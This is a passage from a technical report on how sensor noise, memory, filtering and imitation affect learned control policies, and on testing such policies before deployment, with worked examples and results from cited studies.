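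Memory helps most when the sensors don't measure part of the state, such as velocity, or when large commands are penalised. Neither applies to the example plant, so memory could not lower its state variance.

### Averaging, delay and bias

The average of $n$ readings with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$, but it describes the state as it was $(n-1)/2$ steps ago. If the state moves by $c$ per step, the mean squared error is

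$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{c^2(n-1)^2}{4}.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.09$ and $c=0.05$, this is 0.090 for one reading, 0.028 for four, 0.060 for ten and 0.146 for sixteen. In a feedback loop, the delay can also destabilise the plant. A controller that multiplies the average of the last $n$ readings by a fixed gain can stabilise the example plant when $n$ is at most 10, but not when $n$ is 11 or more.

Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, and it only slowly reduces errors that persist from one reading to the next. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging eight readings cuts the variance by only 23%, instead of the 88% expected for independent errors. At this correlation, a long average needs about 19 times as many readings to be as accurate as it would be with independent errors.

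A policy with memory that trains only on white noise can therefore learn to rely too heavily on its averages. For this reason, *VLD* (2025), which trains navigation policies on a simulated distance to the goal, uses noise with a correlation of 0.9 between steps, along with occasional spikes. One version also gives the policy a confidence value computed from the size of the injected error. *VLD* adds separate noise to this value, which would otherwise reveal the error.

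### Stacked readings

The simplest memory is a stack of the last $k$ readings, which the policy receives as one input. The network learns how to weight the readings without an explicit noise model, but the weights suit only the kind of noise present in training.

A short stack of past readings is often enough. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a cart-pole policy failed with one reading and succeeded with two, while stacks of four, six and twelve gave similar results. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) reports an average return of 77.9 for a simulated humanoid with one reading and 99.1 with eight. With sixteen, the return was lower and varied widely between training runs. The spread at eight readings was ±17.2, so the gain is less certain than the averages suggest.

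A policy may not learn to use the information in its input. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), PPO policies received 32 readings, enough to estimate the hidden part of the state. After ten million steps they did no better than policies with one reading, although the benefit of stacking varied with the implementation. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a search task in which a hand-written rule using only the newest reading found all five beacons in each of 300 episodes. PPO with stacked readings failed to learn such a rule because the detected signals changed places in the input at every step.

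### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network stores a fixed number of values in memory and updates them with each reading. In the simplest version, each value is a leaky average, which the network updates by multiplying the old value by a factor $a$ and adding a term computed from the new reading. A normalised leaky average divides the variance of white noise by $(1+a)/(1-a)$ and lags by $a/(1-a)$ steps. With $a=0.6$ the variance falls fourfold at a delay of 1.5 steps, and with $a=0.99$ it falls about 200-fold at a delay of 99 steps. A network with many different factors can combine fast and slow averages.

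Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, tested this design on a simulated robot arm defending an air-hockey goal. The policy receives 50 readings a second. The arm is held still for five readings, and then the puck's position is missing from the readings for up to 500 ms. Many of the shots come in pairs that give identical readings at the moment the puck's position disappears but head for opposite sides of the goal, so the policy can tell them apart only by remembering earlier readings.

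The teacher was a larger recurrent policy trained on the task reward. The students learned to copy its commands from 20,000 episodes, then went through one round of DAgger. They differed mainly in their memory: none, a stack of ten readings, 64 leaky averages, or a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common nonlinear design. The table gives the percentage of shots saved with a 400 ms blackout. The last two columns come from a later test on new shots, with 5 mm of noise in the visible positions and no retraining.

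| Policy | Parameters | Main test, exact readings | New shots, exact readings | New shots, 5 mm noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5,602 | 44.4 | – | – |
| Ten readings | 7,330 | 86.0 | – | – |
| Leaky averages | 12,002 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| GRU | 28,898 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 92.9 |
| Teacher | – | 98.2 | 97.3 | 96.0 |

The ten-reading stack covers only about 200 ms, so halfway through the blackout it no longer contains any puck positions. The controller still saved 86% of shots, perhaps because the arm had already started moving to the correct side and its position still indicated which side the controller had chosen. Fan and Obst did not establish the cause.

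The linear memory and the GRU were about equally good with exact readings, but the linear memory was ahead by 5.6 percentage points with noise (95% interval 2.8 to 9.0). Fan and Obst do not know why. The students had never trained with noise, so a GRU trained with noise might close the gap. Fan and Obst also did not test correlated or biased tracking errors. In the puck example, a bias of 5 mm shifts the prediction by only 5 mm because it leaves the estimated velocity unchanged. A drift of 1 mm per reading looks like real motion and adds 20 mm of error over the 20 hidden steps.

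### A filter before the policy

The designer can also put a state estimator in front of the policy, as in the LQG controller described earlier. For linear plants with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the designer can build the estimator and the feedback rule independently without losing performance, a result that *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) calls the separation principle. The usual estimator is the Kalman filter, which is sensitive to errors in the assumed noise variance.

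Because the filter contains a model of the plant, it can sometimes detect a bias that averaging cannot. If every reading of the example plant is too high by $b$, then

$$y_{t+1}-1.2\,y_t-u_t=-0.2\,b+w_t+v_{t+1}-1.2\,v_t .$$

The controller has every term on the left side of the equation, so it can average that side over time and divide by −0.2 to estimate $b$. With a noise variance of 0.09 and a disturbance variance of 0.01, the standard error of the estimate is 0.30 after 10 steps and 0.06 after 100. However, a steady wind that pushes the state by −0.2 per step would be indistinguishable from a bias of 1. If the plant's coefficient were 1 instead of 1.2, the bias would cancel out of the equation and could not be estimated from any number of past readings.

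A particle filter does not assume that noise is Gaussian. It keeps many weighted guesses of the state and raises the weight of those that fit each new reading. The designer must still specify how probable each sensor error is. *State Estimation Using Particle Filtering in Adaptive Machine Learning Methods* (2025) put such a filter between a noisy radar and two kinds of learned navigation controller. Both controllers learned better with the filter, and the one trained by reinforcement learning had higher and less variable returns.

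Other designs learn part of the filter. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) uses a recurrent network guided by the Kalman filter's equations to estimate the state and the uncertainty of that estimate. Under non-Gaussian sensor noise, it was more accurate than a realistically tuned Kalman filter and earlier learned filters. In *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Continuous Navigation via Memory-Augmented Kalman Filtering* (2026), a network for drone navigation sets the gain at each step. Fixing the gain at 0.1, so the drone relied almost entirely on its own predictions, led to catastrophic failure, and fixing it at 0.9 also made navigation worse. A learned gain adapts only to differences in noise that appeared in training, so a network trained without sensor bias has not been trained to correct for it.

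### Teachers that know the true state

In a simulator, a teacher policy can train on the exact state, which is much easier than learning from noisy readings. A student with memory then learns to reproduce the teacher's commands from the noisy readings alone. The student learns the filter and the feedback rule together, and the simulator's noise takes the place of an explicit noise model.

A student trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the teacher's commands over all the states that fit the readings. For a linear teacher with gain $k$, this average is $-k$ times the average state, so the student learns the estimator and feedback rule that the separation principle calls for. But if the teacher passes an obstacle on different sides in those states, the average command steers into it, as in the earlier example of too much training noise. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial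 Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher inimitable. A teacher that knows the state also does not need to slow down to collect more readings, so the student cannot learn to do so from the teacher.

Changing a teacher's training conditions can make the teacher easier to imitate. *To Distill or Decide?* trained teachers for a simulated humanoid and dog with different levels of motor noise, then ran them all at a noise level of 0.2. The teachers trained at 0.2 were not the easiest to imitate, and students generally performed better when their teachers were easier to imitate.

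The student can also learn to cope with bias if the simulator draws a new bias for each episode and the student has enough memory to infer it.

### Copycat policies

A cloned policy with memory can learn to repeat the previous command, a shortcut that is unavailable to a memoryless policy. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous command is wrong only once in the recording, when the light changes, but in the car it would never set off. Two recent camera images are enough to work out the previous command, so the policy can copy it even when it is not among the inputs.

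Sensor noise makes the shortcut more attractive, as the example plant shows. The expert sees the true state and applies $u_t=-0.7\,x_t$. The clone receives a reading with noise variance 0.09 and the previous command, and the disturbance variance is 0.01. In the recordings, the previous command reveals the previous state exactly, so regression gives the noisy reading little weight:

$$u_t=0.45\,u_{t-1}-0.07\,y_t .$$

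In deployment, the previous command is the clone's own prediction and can no longer be used to infer the previous state. Deviations then grow by 8% per step. A Kalman filter followed by the expert's rule has almost the same form but different weights, 0.29 and −0.29, and is stable. Yet the unstable clone predicts the expert's commands on held-out recordings more accurately than any other linear rule with these two inputs.

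This is overfitting only in the looser sense, because more recordings would not change the weights. Wen and colleagues point out that adding history often improves the fit to held-out demonstrations but lowers the reward. In this report's terms, the generalisation gap in imitation loss is small and the shift gap in cost is large.

The experiments used six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions but no velocities. A small network, trained to predict each command from the previous nine, served as a test for copying earlier commands. The clones' commands were more predictable than the expert's on all six robots, and on Hopper the prediction error was an eighth of the expert's. The clones that were most predictable relative to their expert also tended to earn the smallest share of its reward.

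Their remedy trains a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous command from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns to prevent this. Consecutive commands are so similar that removing all information about the previous one would also remove what the policy needs to predict the next. The adversary therefore also receives the next command, so the policy only has to remove information about the previous command that the next one doesn't contain. A further penalty limits the total information in the features. The table gives average rewards for four of the robots.

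| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |

A second observation helped on five of the six robots even without the remedy, so the copycat effect usually reduced the benefit of history without cancelling it. On Hopper, the adversary alone raised the error in predicting the expert's next command about tenfold but more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. DAgger did better still. It addresses the cause directly because the expert labels histories that the clone produced, but it needs the expert to answer 1,000 queries, or 500,000 for the humanoid. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement from their method with camera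 images.

Another approach is to remove past readings at random during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system that removes the car's past positions from half of its training examples, so that the network has to use the rest of the scene. Wen and colleagues found that random removal did worse than plain two-observation cloning on five of their six robots.

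### Longer histories in diffusion policies

Diffusion policies can instead depend too little on their past commands. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the predictability test on three simulated tasks. Policies trained by ordinary regression copied too much, while the diffusion policies' commands depended on earlier ones 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did. Torne and colleagues then trained the policy to predict its past commands as well as future ones. On four real tasks that required memory, its average success rate was 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies given the history but not trained to predict past commands almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

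Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute such failures to the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations cover few of the histories the policy will produce. In one task, a robot types a fixed seven-digit password and must remember how many buttons it has pressed. When the researchers trained the network to output this number, its accuracy improved on unseen demonstrations but dropped from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. Their solution keeps only a few key images from the past, such as the moments when a button was pressed, so that histories in deployment look more like those in training.

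Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found long histories less troublesome. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table and later returns it to where it started. Although this requires memory, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones when trained on half the usual amount of data. With the usual amount, the long-history policies did better. Those that managed to push the block back usually chose the correct side, so their failures came mainly from poor pushing rather than poor memory. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting. When data was limited, training one policy on histories of several lengths increased success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task.

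The three groups disagree about details that affect these comparisons. Torne and colleagues first train the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then freeze it, mainly to save computation. Mark and colleagues found that freezing substantially worsened results, while Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing contributed to Torne's success. Agarwal and colleagues also found that one common network design failed badly with long histories while another did not, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism. In these tasks, controllers use memory to recall past events, so the results give little evidence about using memory to average out sensor noise.

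### Several sensors on a distillation column

Averaging several sensors with independent errors reduces noise as much as averaging the same number of past readings, but without the delay. More sensors also give a network more ways to depend on the exact noise it trained with.

*Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (Turan and Jäschke, 2024) studies neural network controllers on a simulated distillation column with 25 stages and 50 state variables. The column separates two liquids by repeated boiling and condensation. The controller sets how much liquid returns at the top and how much vapour rises from the bottom, to keep the lighter component close to 99% of the top product and 1% of the bottom product. The flow, composition and liquid fraction of the feed change unpredictably.

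They trained memoryless networks of about 1,000 parameters by simulating the column under the network's control and following the gradient of the resulting cost. The networks differed in their inputs:

- The all-sensor controller received 30 measurements: 25 stage temperatures, three properties of the feed, and the amounts of liquid at the two ends.
- The regularised controller started with the same 30. A penalty on the input weights pushed the less useful ones towards zero, which left nine: seven temperatures, six of them from stages 1 to 10, and the feed's flow and liquid fraction.
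- The selected controller received four temperatures spread along the column, chosen to resemble conventional column control.

The training errors were drawn from Gaussian distributions cut off at fixed limits. For temperature, the standard deviation was about 0.23 K and the limit was 0.775 K. Each error stayed constant throughout a training run, so it acted as a bias. Turan and Jäschke argue that the controller could not learn to recognise this bias because it had no memory. The table gives the total cost over a test sequence of feed changes, excluding start-up. The benchmark is a model predictive controller that receives the exact full state.

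| Controller | Measurements | Cost without noise | Average cost with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Exact state | 0.0076 | – |
| All-sensor | 30 | 0.0092 | 0.0096 |
| Regularised | 9 | 0.0142 | 0.0157 |
| Selected | 4 | 0.0087 | 0.0094 |

The four-sensor controller did slightly better than the 30-sensor one. Because the 30-sensor controller could have ignored the other 26 measurements, this shows that training did not find the best 30-sensor controller. Another 30-sensor network, trained without noise, gave commands that were much more sensitive to sensor errors, although the column's temperatures stayed similar.

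Turan and Jäschke then tested the controllers with every error at one end of its range, so that each thermometer was wrong by 0.775 K. The selected controller regulated the column best, while the all-sensor controller regulated it worst and gave the most variable commands. Turan and Jäschke suggest that the all-sensor controller had learned to cancel errors by combining many measurements instead of becoming less sensitive to each one, and that the cancellation failed when the noise changed.

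This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Independent errors at the extremes still cancel in an average, because only their variance affects the result. The extreme errors were about 3.3 times the training standard deviation, so in a linear loop the cost added by noise would rise about 11-fold. Applying this increase to the table gives 0.014 for the all-sensor controller, 0.017 for the selected one and 0.031 for the regularised one, so the all-sensor controller would still perform best. Something else must therefore cause the reversal, such as the network's nonlinearity or errors with the same sign on many sensors. Turan and Jäschke show this test only as plots for individual controllers, without costs, so the size of the difference is unknown.

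The controllers also measured different quantities. The all-sensor and regularised controllers could react to changes in the feed before the column's temperatures moved, which works well only if the model is accurate. In another test, without sensor noise, the column received 10% more returning liquid and 10% less vapour than commanded. The selected controller again did best of the three networks. Noise cancellation cannot explain that result, so part of its robustness probably came from having to correct the temperatures it observed.

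None of the networks could remove a lasting offset, because that requires a controller to accumulate past errors. Turan and Jäschke propose giving the network an extra state as memory, but warn that it might then overfit to the particular biases and model errors used in training.

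## Tests before deployment and results on physical machines

Turan and Jäschke's column controllers ranked differently when the sensor errors or the actuators changed, so a single test could have favoured the wrong controller. Before a learned policy runs a physical machine, its designer needs to know how fast performance falls as conditions change, and at what point the plant fails.

### Designing a noise test

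The designer should split the random seeds into three groups: one for training, one for choosing among the trained policies, and one for the final test. Reusing the second group for the final test inflates the score, because the chosen policy scored highest partly by luck. If the scores of 100 saved versions of a policy differ only by chance, the best five average about two standard deviations above the mean of all 100. The designer should also test every policy with the same gusts and sensor errors, so that none has easier conditions.

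A single score depends on which noise levels the test includes. For the example plant, the rule trained with noise of 0.1 has a lower state variance than the rule trained with noise of 0.3 when averaged over test noise of 0 and 0.1 (0.016 against 0.022). If the test also includes noise of 0.3 and 0.6, the order reverses (0.10 against 0.08). Plotting each rule's performance against noise level shows where the two curves cross.

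The kind of noise matters as much as its level. The next table gives the root-mean-square size of the state, once the loop has settled, for gains of 0.5 and 1.7 on the example plant. The sensor error has size $\varepsilon$ at every step, and there is no disturbance.

| Sensor error | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $1.67\,\varepsilon$ | $1.13\,\varepsilon$ |
| Random sign at each step | $0.70\,\varepsilon$ | $1.96\,\varepsilon$ |
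| Alternating sign | $0.29\,\varepsilon$ | $3.40\,\varepsilon$ |

The gain of 1.7 does better in the test with a constant bias, and the gain of 0.5 does better in the other two tests. A vibration at half the sampling rate produces an alternating error. This is the worst error sequence within $\pm\varepsilon$ for the gain of 1.7, while the constant bias is the worst for the gain of 0.5.

Averages also hide rare failures, such as the collisions in the two-robot experiment by Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues. Testers should therefore count failures separately and do enough runs to detect them. After 100 runs without a failure, a true failure rate of 3% is still plausible.

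The designer should record the policy's score on exact readings and the score of a controller that ignores the sensors. The second score shows whether the noisy readings are still worth using.

### Searching for the smallest deviation that causes failure

A sweep covers one or two kinds of deviation at a time, and combinations quickly become too numerous to test. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) instead search for the smallest change in the plant that makes a trained controller break a stated requirement.

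They write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on quantities that vary over time. For a simulated car that must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, it is

$$\Box\,\big(|p|<C_1\;\wedge\;|v|<C_2\big),$$

where $p$ is the sideways position, $v$ the velocity, and the box means "at every moment". STL can also express deadlines, such as a vehicle having to stop within three seconds, which are hard to write as a reward.

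Each run then gets a robustness value, which measures how far it was from breaking the requirement. For the car, this is the smallest margin to either limit at any moment of the run. A negative value means the car broke the requirement.

The next step is to list the possible deviations as parameters, with a range for each and a nominal point that represents the training conditions. A controller tolerates a deviation if no run under that deviation has a negative robustness value.

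The example plant shows why combinations matter. Suppose the rule $u_t=-0.5\,y_t$ must keep the state between −1 and 1 from any start between −0.5 and 0.5. Allow a constant sensor bias $b$ and an actuator that applies only a fraction $m$ of each command, so that

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t-0.5\,m\,(x_t+b).$$

With $m$ between 0.4 and 1, the rule eventually breaks the requirement once $b>1-0.4/m$. A bias alone must exceed 0.6 to cause a failure, and a loss of actuator strength alone must reach 60%, but a bias of 0.37 combined with a 37% loss is enough. The smallest failing deviation is 0.52, measured as a straight-line distance from the nominal point, whereas a test that varied one parameter at a time would give 0.6.

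No such formula exists for a neural policy on a complicated plant, so Zhang and colleagues use a two-layer search. The lower layer holds the deviation fixed and searches for the starting state or outside input that gives the lowest robustness value. The upper layer uses these results to generate new deviations, favouring those that cause failures and lie close to the nominal point. Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones.

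The search can optionally measure how similar the worst run under each deviation is to the worst run under nominal conditions. If a policy has overfitted to its training conditions, this similarity should fall as the plant departs from them. Two deviations of the simulated car had almost equal robustness values, 0.130 and 0.125, but similarities of 0.900 and 0.995. The lower similarity suggested that the direction of the first deviation was more likely to lead to a failure.

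The table gives the smallest failing deviation that each method found in three runs of 10,000 simulations. The one-layer search uses existing tools and adds the distance and the robustness value to get a single score.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
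| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search found smaller failing deviations than the one-layer search wherever both could run, and the similarity measure helped on four of the six systems. The distances should not be compared between systems, because they appear to be fractions of the allowed range chosen for each parameter.

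A search that finds no failures does not rule them out. For the lunar lander, the one-layer search found no failure in 30,000 simulations, although one existed very close to the nominal point. Every value in the table is only an upper limit on the smallest failing deviation, since a better search might find a smaller one.

The six tests varied masses, forces, wind, gravity, steering response, flow rates and the behaviour of the car in front, but not sensor noise. The definition allows for sensor errors, and a designer could add a bias, delay or dropout rate as a parameter. Gaussian noise is a problem, as in robust synthesis, because it has no upper limit and the definition rules out even one failing run. The designer has to cap the errors or accept a small probability of failure. Zhang and colleagues leave the probabilistic version to future work.

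### Random errors and chosen errors

A policy can pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail when an adversary chooses errors of the same size, because random errors partly cancel. Suppose a policy reads $d$ sensors and its command changes by $s$ per unit of error in each. Independent errors of size $\varepsilon$ and random sign typically change the command by $\sqrt d\,s\,\varepsilon$, but errors whose signs all push the command the same way change it by $d\,s\,\varepsilon$. The aligned errors have 5.5 times the effect with 30 sensors and 100 times the effect with 10,000 camera pixels. Random sampling almost never aligns that many signs.

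Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, tested a learned pendulum controller on 40,000 randomly perturbed states within fixed bounds, and 0.03% led to an unsafe run. They then searched for perturbations with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of the safety margin to the runs so far and uses it to pick the most promising perturbation to try next. In this search, 8.72% of the runs were unsafe.

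The second figure shows that failures were common in states that random sampling rarely reached. It does not measure the probability of failure in use, because the search concentrates on dangerous states. Xiong and colleagues moved the pendulum itself and let the controller read its new state correctly. The same argument applies to sensor errors, but the figures may differ.

Sensor errors chosen to cause failure matter even without an attacker, because physical sensors can produce similar errors. On the example plant with a gain of 0.5, the worst possible sequence is a constant bias, which real sensors often have. A shared cause, such as a temperature change that affects every thermometer, can also align the errors of many sensors.

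### Noise in traffic-signal control

Traffic lights run by reinforcement learning show how much the effect of noise can vary from one controlled system to another. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers in one traffic simulator and ran them in another, which stood in for the real world. The ten road networks came from five cities and had between 1 and 16 signals each. The researchers first adjusted the simulators until their average travel times differed by at most 19 seconds. They then introduced one mismatch at a time, in the sensors, the execution of commands, the traffic dynamics or the objective.

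One of their two learned controllers was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run value of each signal phase and selects the phase with the highest value. The table shows how many seconds longer the DQN's average travel time was in the second simulator than in the training simulator, for different standard deviations of Gaussian noise added to its readings.

| Network | No noise | Noise 3 | Noise 5 | Noise 10 | Noise 20 |
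|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, 1 signal | 6 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Cologne, 1 signal | 13 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| Tempe, 1 signal | 8 | 14 | 20 | 36 | 84 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 signals | 19 | 187 | 270 | 423 | 434 |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 9 | 251 | 989 | 1,331 | 1,167 |

The first column matters because part of each increase comes from the difference between the simulators. At a noise level of 5, the Cologne controller lost less than a second to noise, while the Bullhead City controller lost about 16 minutes.

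Very little of the DQN's loss in Bullhead City was an unavoidable result of noise. At the same noise level, the DQN's average travel time was 1,107 seconds, compared with 183 seconds for lights that changed on a fixed 30-second schedule without sensors. A simple rule that gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction averaged 130 seconds with noisy readings, and the best possible controller would do at least as well.

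Congestion probably explains part of the difference between networks. Suppose a junction can serve 1,500 vehicles an hour and noisy readings waste a tenth of the green time, reducing its capacity to 1,350. Drivers hardly notice if 900 vehicles arrive each hour, but if 1,400 arrive, the queue grows by 50 vehicles an hour. Al Rafi and colleagues found that the largest losses tended to occur on congested networks, although Tempe's single junction was an exception. They measured congestion by travel time, which also depends on route length.

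They also tried six remedies for sensor mismatches. In Bullhead City, at a noise level of 5, all six cut the increase from 989 seconds to between 12 and 43. On the single junction in Ingolstadt, none of them beat the untreated controller at that level. Domain randomisation, which trained the controller with random noise, failed detectors and limited detection range, raised the increase there from 10 seconds to 65. On a Hangzhou network with 16 signals, the increase under domain randomisation fell from 420 seconds at a noise level of 3 to about 295 at a level of 20. The noise in the test therefore can't explain that controller's poor results, and the training had probably produced a poor policy.

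Averaged across all the sensor mismatches, the best remedy was a network that estimated the true readings and passed its estimates to the controller. This fits the earlier results on filters. However, no remedy helped in every setting, and in some settings with failed detectors, even the best one did worse than no remedy.

These comparisons are biased towards the remedies, because each treated controller's score is the average of its best five checkpoints in the second simulator, while the untreated controller was evaluated only once. A remedy that still does worse has clearly failed, but a small improvement could come from selecting the best checkpoints. The benchmark also used only one training seed, so some differences between networks may be due to chance.

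Such tests should include detector failure because it is common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% reported no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. In the benchmark, failed detectors reported zero for the whole episode, which a controller can easily treat as an empty lane. Even so, this fault had the smallest median effect of the sensor mismatches, and a short detection range had the largest.

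### Forecasting with faulty sensors

Clean tests can also fail to distinguish models that behave very differently under faults. In *Robustness and Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Windmann, Steude and Niggemann (2023) trained networks to forecast the water levels in three connected tanks. The networks used 250 time steps of readings to predict the next 50, but did not control the tanks.

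In the fault test, half of the inputs contained a single wrong value, and the other half contained readings from a sensor stuck at zero for up to 50 steps. The researchers kept the faults out of the last few input steps and out of the values to be predicted. In another test, they tripled the noise on all sensors. The table gives the mean squared errors of four of the seven networks.

| Network | Standard conditions | Sensor faults | Tripled noise |
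|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | 0.32 | 0.98 | 2.34 |
| Recurrent network | 0.33 | 2.97 | 2.48 |
| Convolutional network | 0.38 | 5.65 | 2.77 |
| Transformer | 0.38 | 15.55 | 3.78 |

The transformer and the plain network have almost the same error under standard conditions. With faults, the transformer's error is 16 times that of the plain network. In one example, the transformer predicted a high level in a tank that had just been emptied, which is physically impossible in that process.

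Most of the increase in the last column may be unavoidable, because the values to be predicted are themselves noisy readings, and no model can predict their random errors. Tripling the standard deviation of the noise multiplies its variance by nine. If the noise contributed 0.25 to the error under standard conditions, it would contribute 2.25 in this test, nearly all of the plain network's 2.34. The transformer's error was 1.44 higher than the plain network's, and that excess was certainly avoidable.

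Windmann and colleagues could train only fairly small transformers because of hardware limits, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones. Further training with added noise reduced the transformer's error under faults from 15.55 to 9.40, but raised its error under standard conditions from 0.38 to 0.54.

### Separating sensor noise from delay and model error

When a policy performs badly on a real machine, sensor noise is only one possible cause. In the drone flights of Mysore and colleagues, for instance, the gyroscope was noisy and the simulated dynamics were also wrong. Researchers can introduce these problems separately in a simulator.

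Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, did this for a policy that steers robots around fixed and moving obstacles. The policy receives distances to nearby surfaces, the estimated positions and velocities of up to five moving obstacles, and the robot's own motion. It outputs a velocity, which a lower-level controller carries out. They trained it in a clean simulator and then tested it with five perturbations:

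- Gaussian noise in the inputs.
- Random loss of moving obstacles from the policy's input, to imitate a detector that misses them. During training with perturbations, the probability of a loss was 30%.
- Delays of up to 0.1 seconds in the inputs.
- Delays of up to 0.04 seconds in the commands.
- A lower-level controller whose gain was up to 40% too high or too low.

Missed obstacles lowered the success rate the most, by more than 5%. Input noise, delay and the wrong controller gain each lowered it by about 1 to 3%. All the perturbations together lowered it by over 10%, and by over 15% among dense obstacles. The individual losses add up to between about 9% and 17%, so the perturbations need not have made one another worse, although Xu and colleagues describe the combined effect as compounded. Control effort, the average rate at which the commanded velocity changed, rose about 2.5-fold under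 the combined perturbations, and input noise contributed most.

They then trained the policy further with the perturbations switched on, following the clean-first schedule described earlier. The main policy is a transformer that receives two seconds of history. To see what this memory added, they trained a convolutional network the same way but gave it only the current time step. The table gives success rates at medium obstacle density, tested with all perturbations, and the control effort averaged over all environments.

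| Policy | Further training with perturbations | Fixed obstacles | Fixed and moving obstacles | Control effort (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | No | 99.4% | 86.3% | 0.093 |
| Current step only | Yes | 68.9% | 85.8% | 0.081 |
| With history | No | 99.8% | 81.1% | 0.043 |
| With history | Yes | 99.9% | 88.3% | 0.048 |

Training with perturbations helped the policy with history and badly harmed the one without. The harm occurred in a test with only fixed obstacles, so missed detections of moving obstacles during the test cannot explain it. The two networks also differ in structure, so memory may not be the only reason for the contrast.

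The net benefit is smaller than the comparison within the transformer suggests. Averaged over all environments, the final policy succeeded in 94.1% of runs, compared with 92.9% for the network without history or perturbed training. The gain in control effort was clearer, with the final policy using about half as much.

Xu and colleagues next tested the policy in another simulator with different physics, sensor models and robot parameters. Its success rate stayed at 99 to 100% among fixed obstacles, and was between 81% and 94% with moving ones. These rates are close to those in the first simulator, although each is based on only 100 runs. The policy also steered a quadcopter and a four-legged robot without retraining. Xu and colleagues assessed those runs qualitatively, so the results show that the policy works on hardware but not how much sensor noise reduces its performance there.

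On a real machine, a designer can estimate how much of the state variance comes from sensor noise by adding more noise in software. Suppose the example plant runs with a gain of 0.5 and has a state variance of 0.064. The designer adds white noise of variance 0.09 to each reading before the policy receives it, and the state variance rises to 0.108. Each unit of noise variance therefore adds about 0.49 to the state variance. If a separate test shows that the sensor's own noise also has variance 0.09, that noise accounts for 0.044 of the original 0.064. The other 0.020 comes from disturbances and would remain with a perfect sensor. The calculation assumes a linear loop and white noise, so for a neural policy it holds only for small changes.

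A more direct test is to replace the sensor with a better one, if the laboratory has one. A motion-capture system, which tracks markers with fixed cameras, can give the policy nearly exact positions. If the robot still performs badly, the fault lies mainly in the dynamics, the actuators or the policy itself.

### Fitting the noise model to real sensors

To simulate a real sensor's errors instead of guessing them, a designer needs recordings of the sensor alongside a more accurate reference. Subtracting the reference value from the sensor's reading gives the error at each step.

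The pattern of these errors over time separates white noise from drift. Suppose that, after subtracting a constant bias, the error consists of white noise with variance $W$ and a drift with variance $D$ whose correlation between successive steps is $\rho$. The covariances between errors zero, one and two steps apart are then

$$\gamma_0=W+D,\qquad \gamma_1=\rho D,\qquad \gamma_2=\rho^2D .$$

If the recording gives $\gamma_0=0.090$, $\gamma_1=0.045$ and $\gamma_2=0.0405$, then $\rho=\gamma_2/\gamma_1=0.9$, $D=\gamma_1/\rho=0.05$ and $W=\gamma_0-D=0.04$. A simulator with white noise of variance 0.09 would match the size of the errors but not their correlation over time, which limits how much averaging can reduce them.

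Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used fitted error models in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Their drone estimated its position from an onboard camera and inertial sensors while a motion-capture system recorded its actual position. They fitted Gaussian processes to the difference so that the simulator could generate new, realistic sequences of estimation errors. They fitted a second model to the difference between the simulated and real dynamics, then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator. The resulting policy won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The races show that the whole method works on hardware, but not how much the perception model and the dynamics model each contributed.

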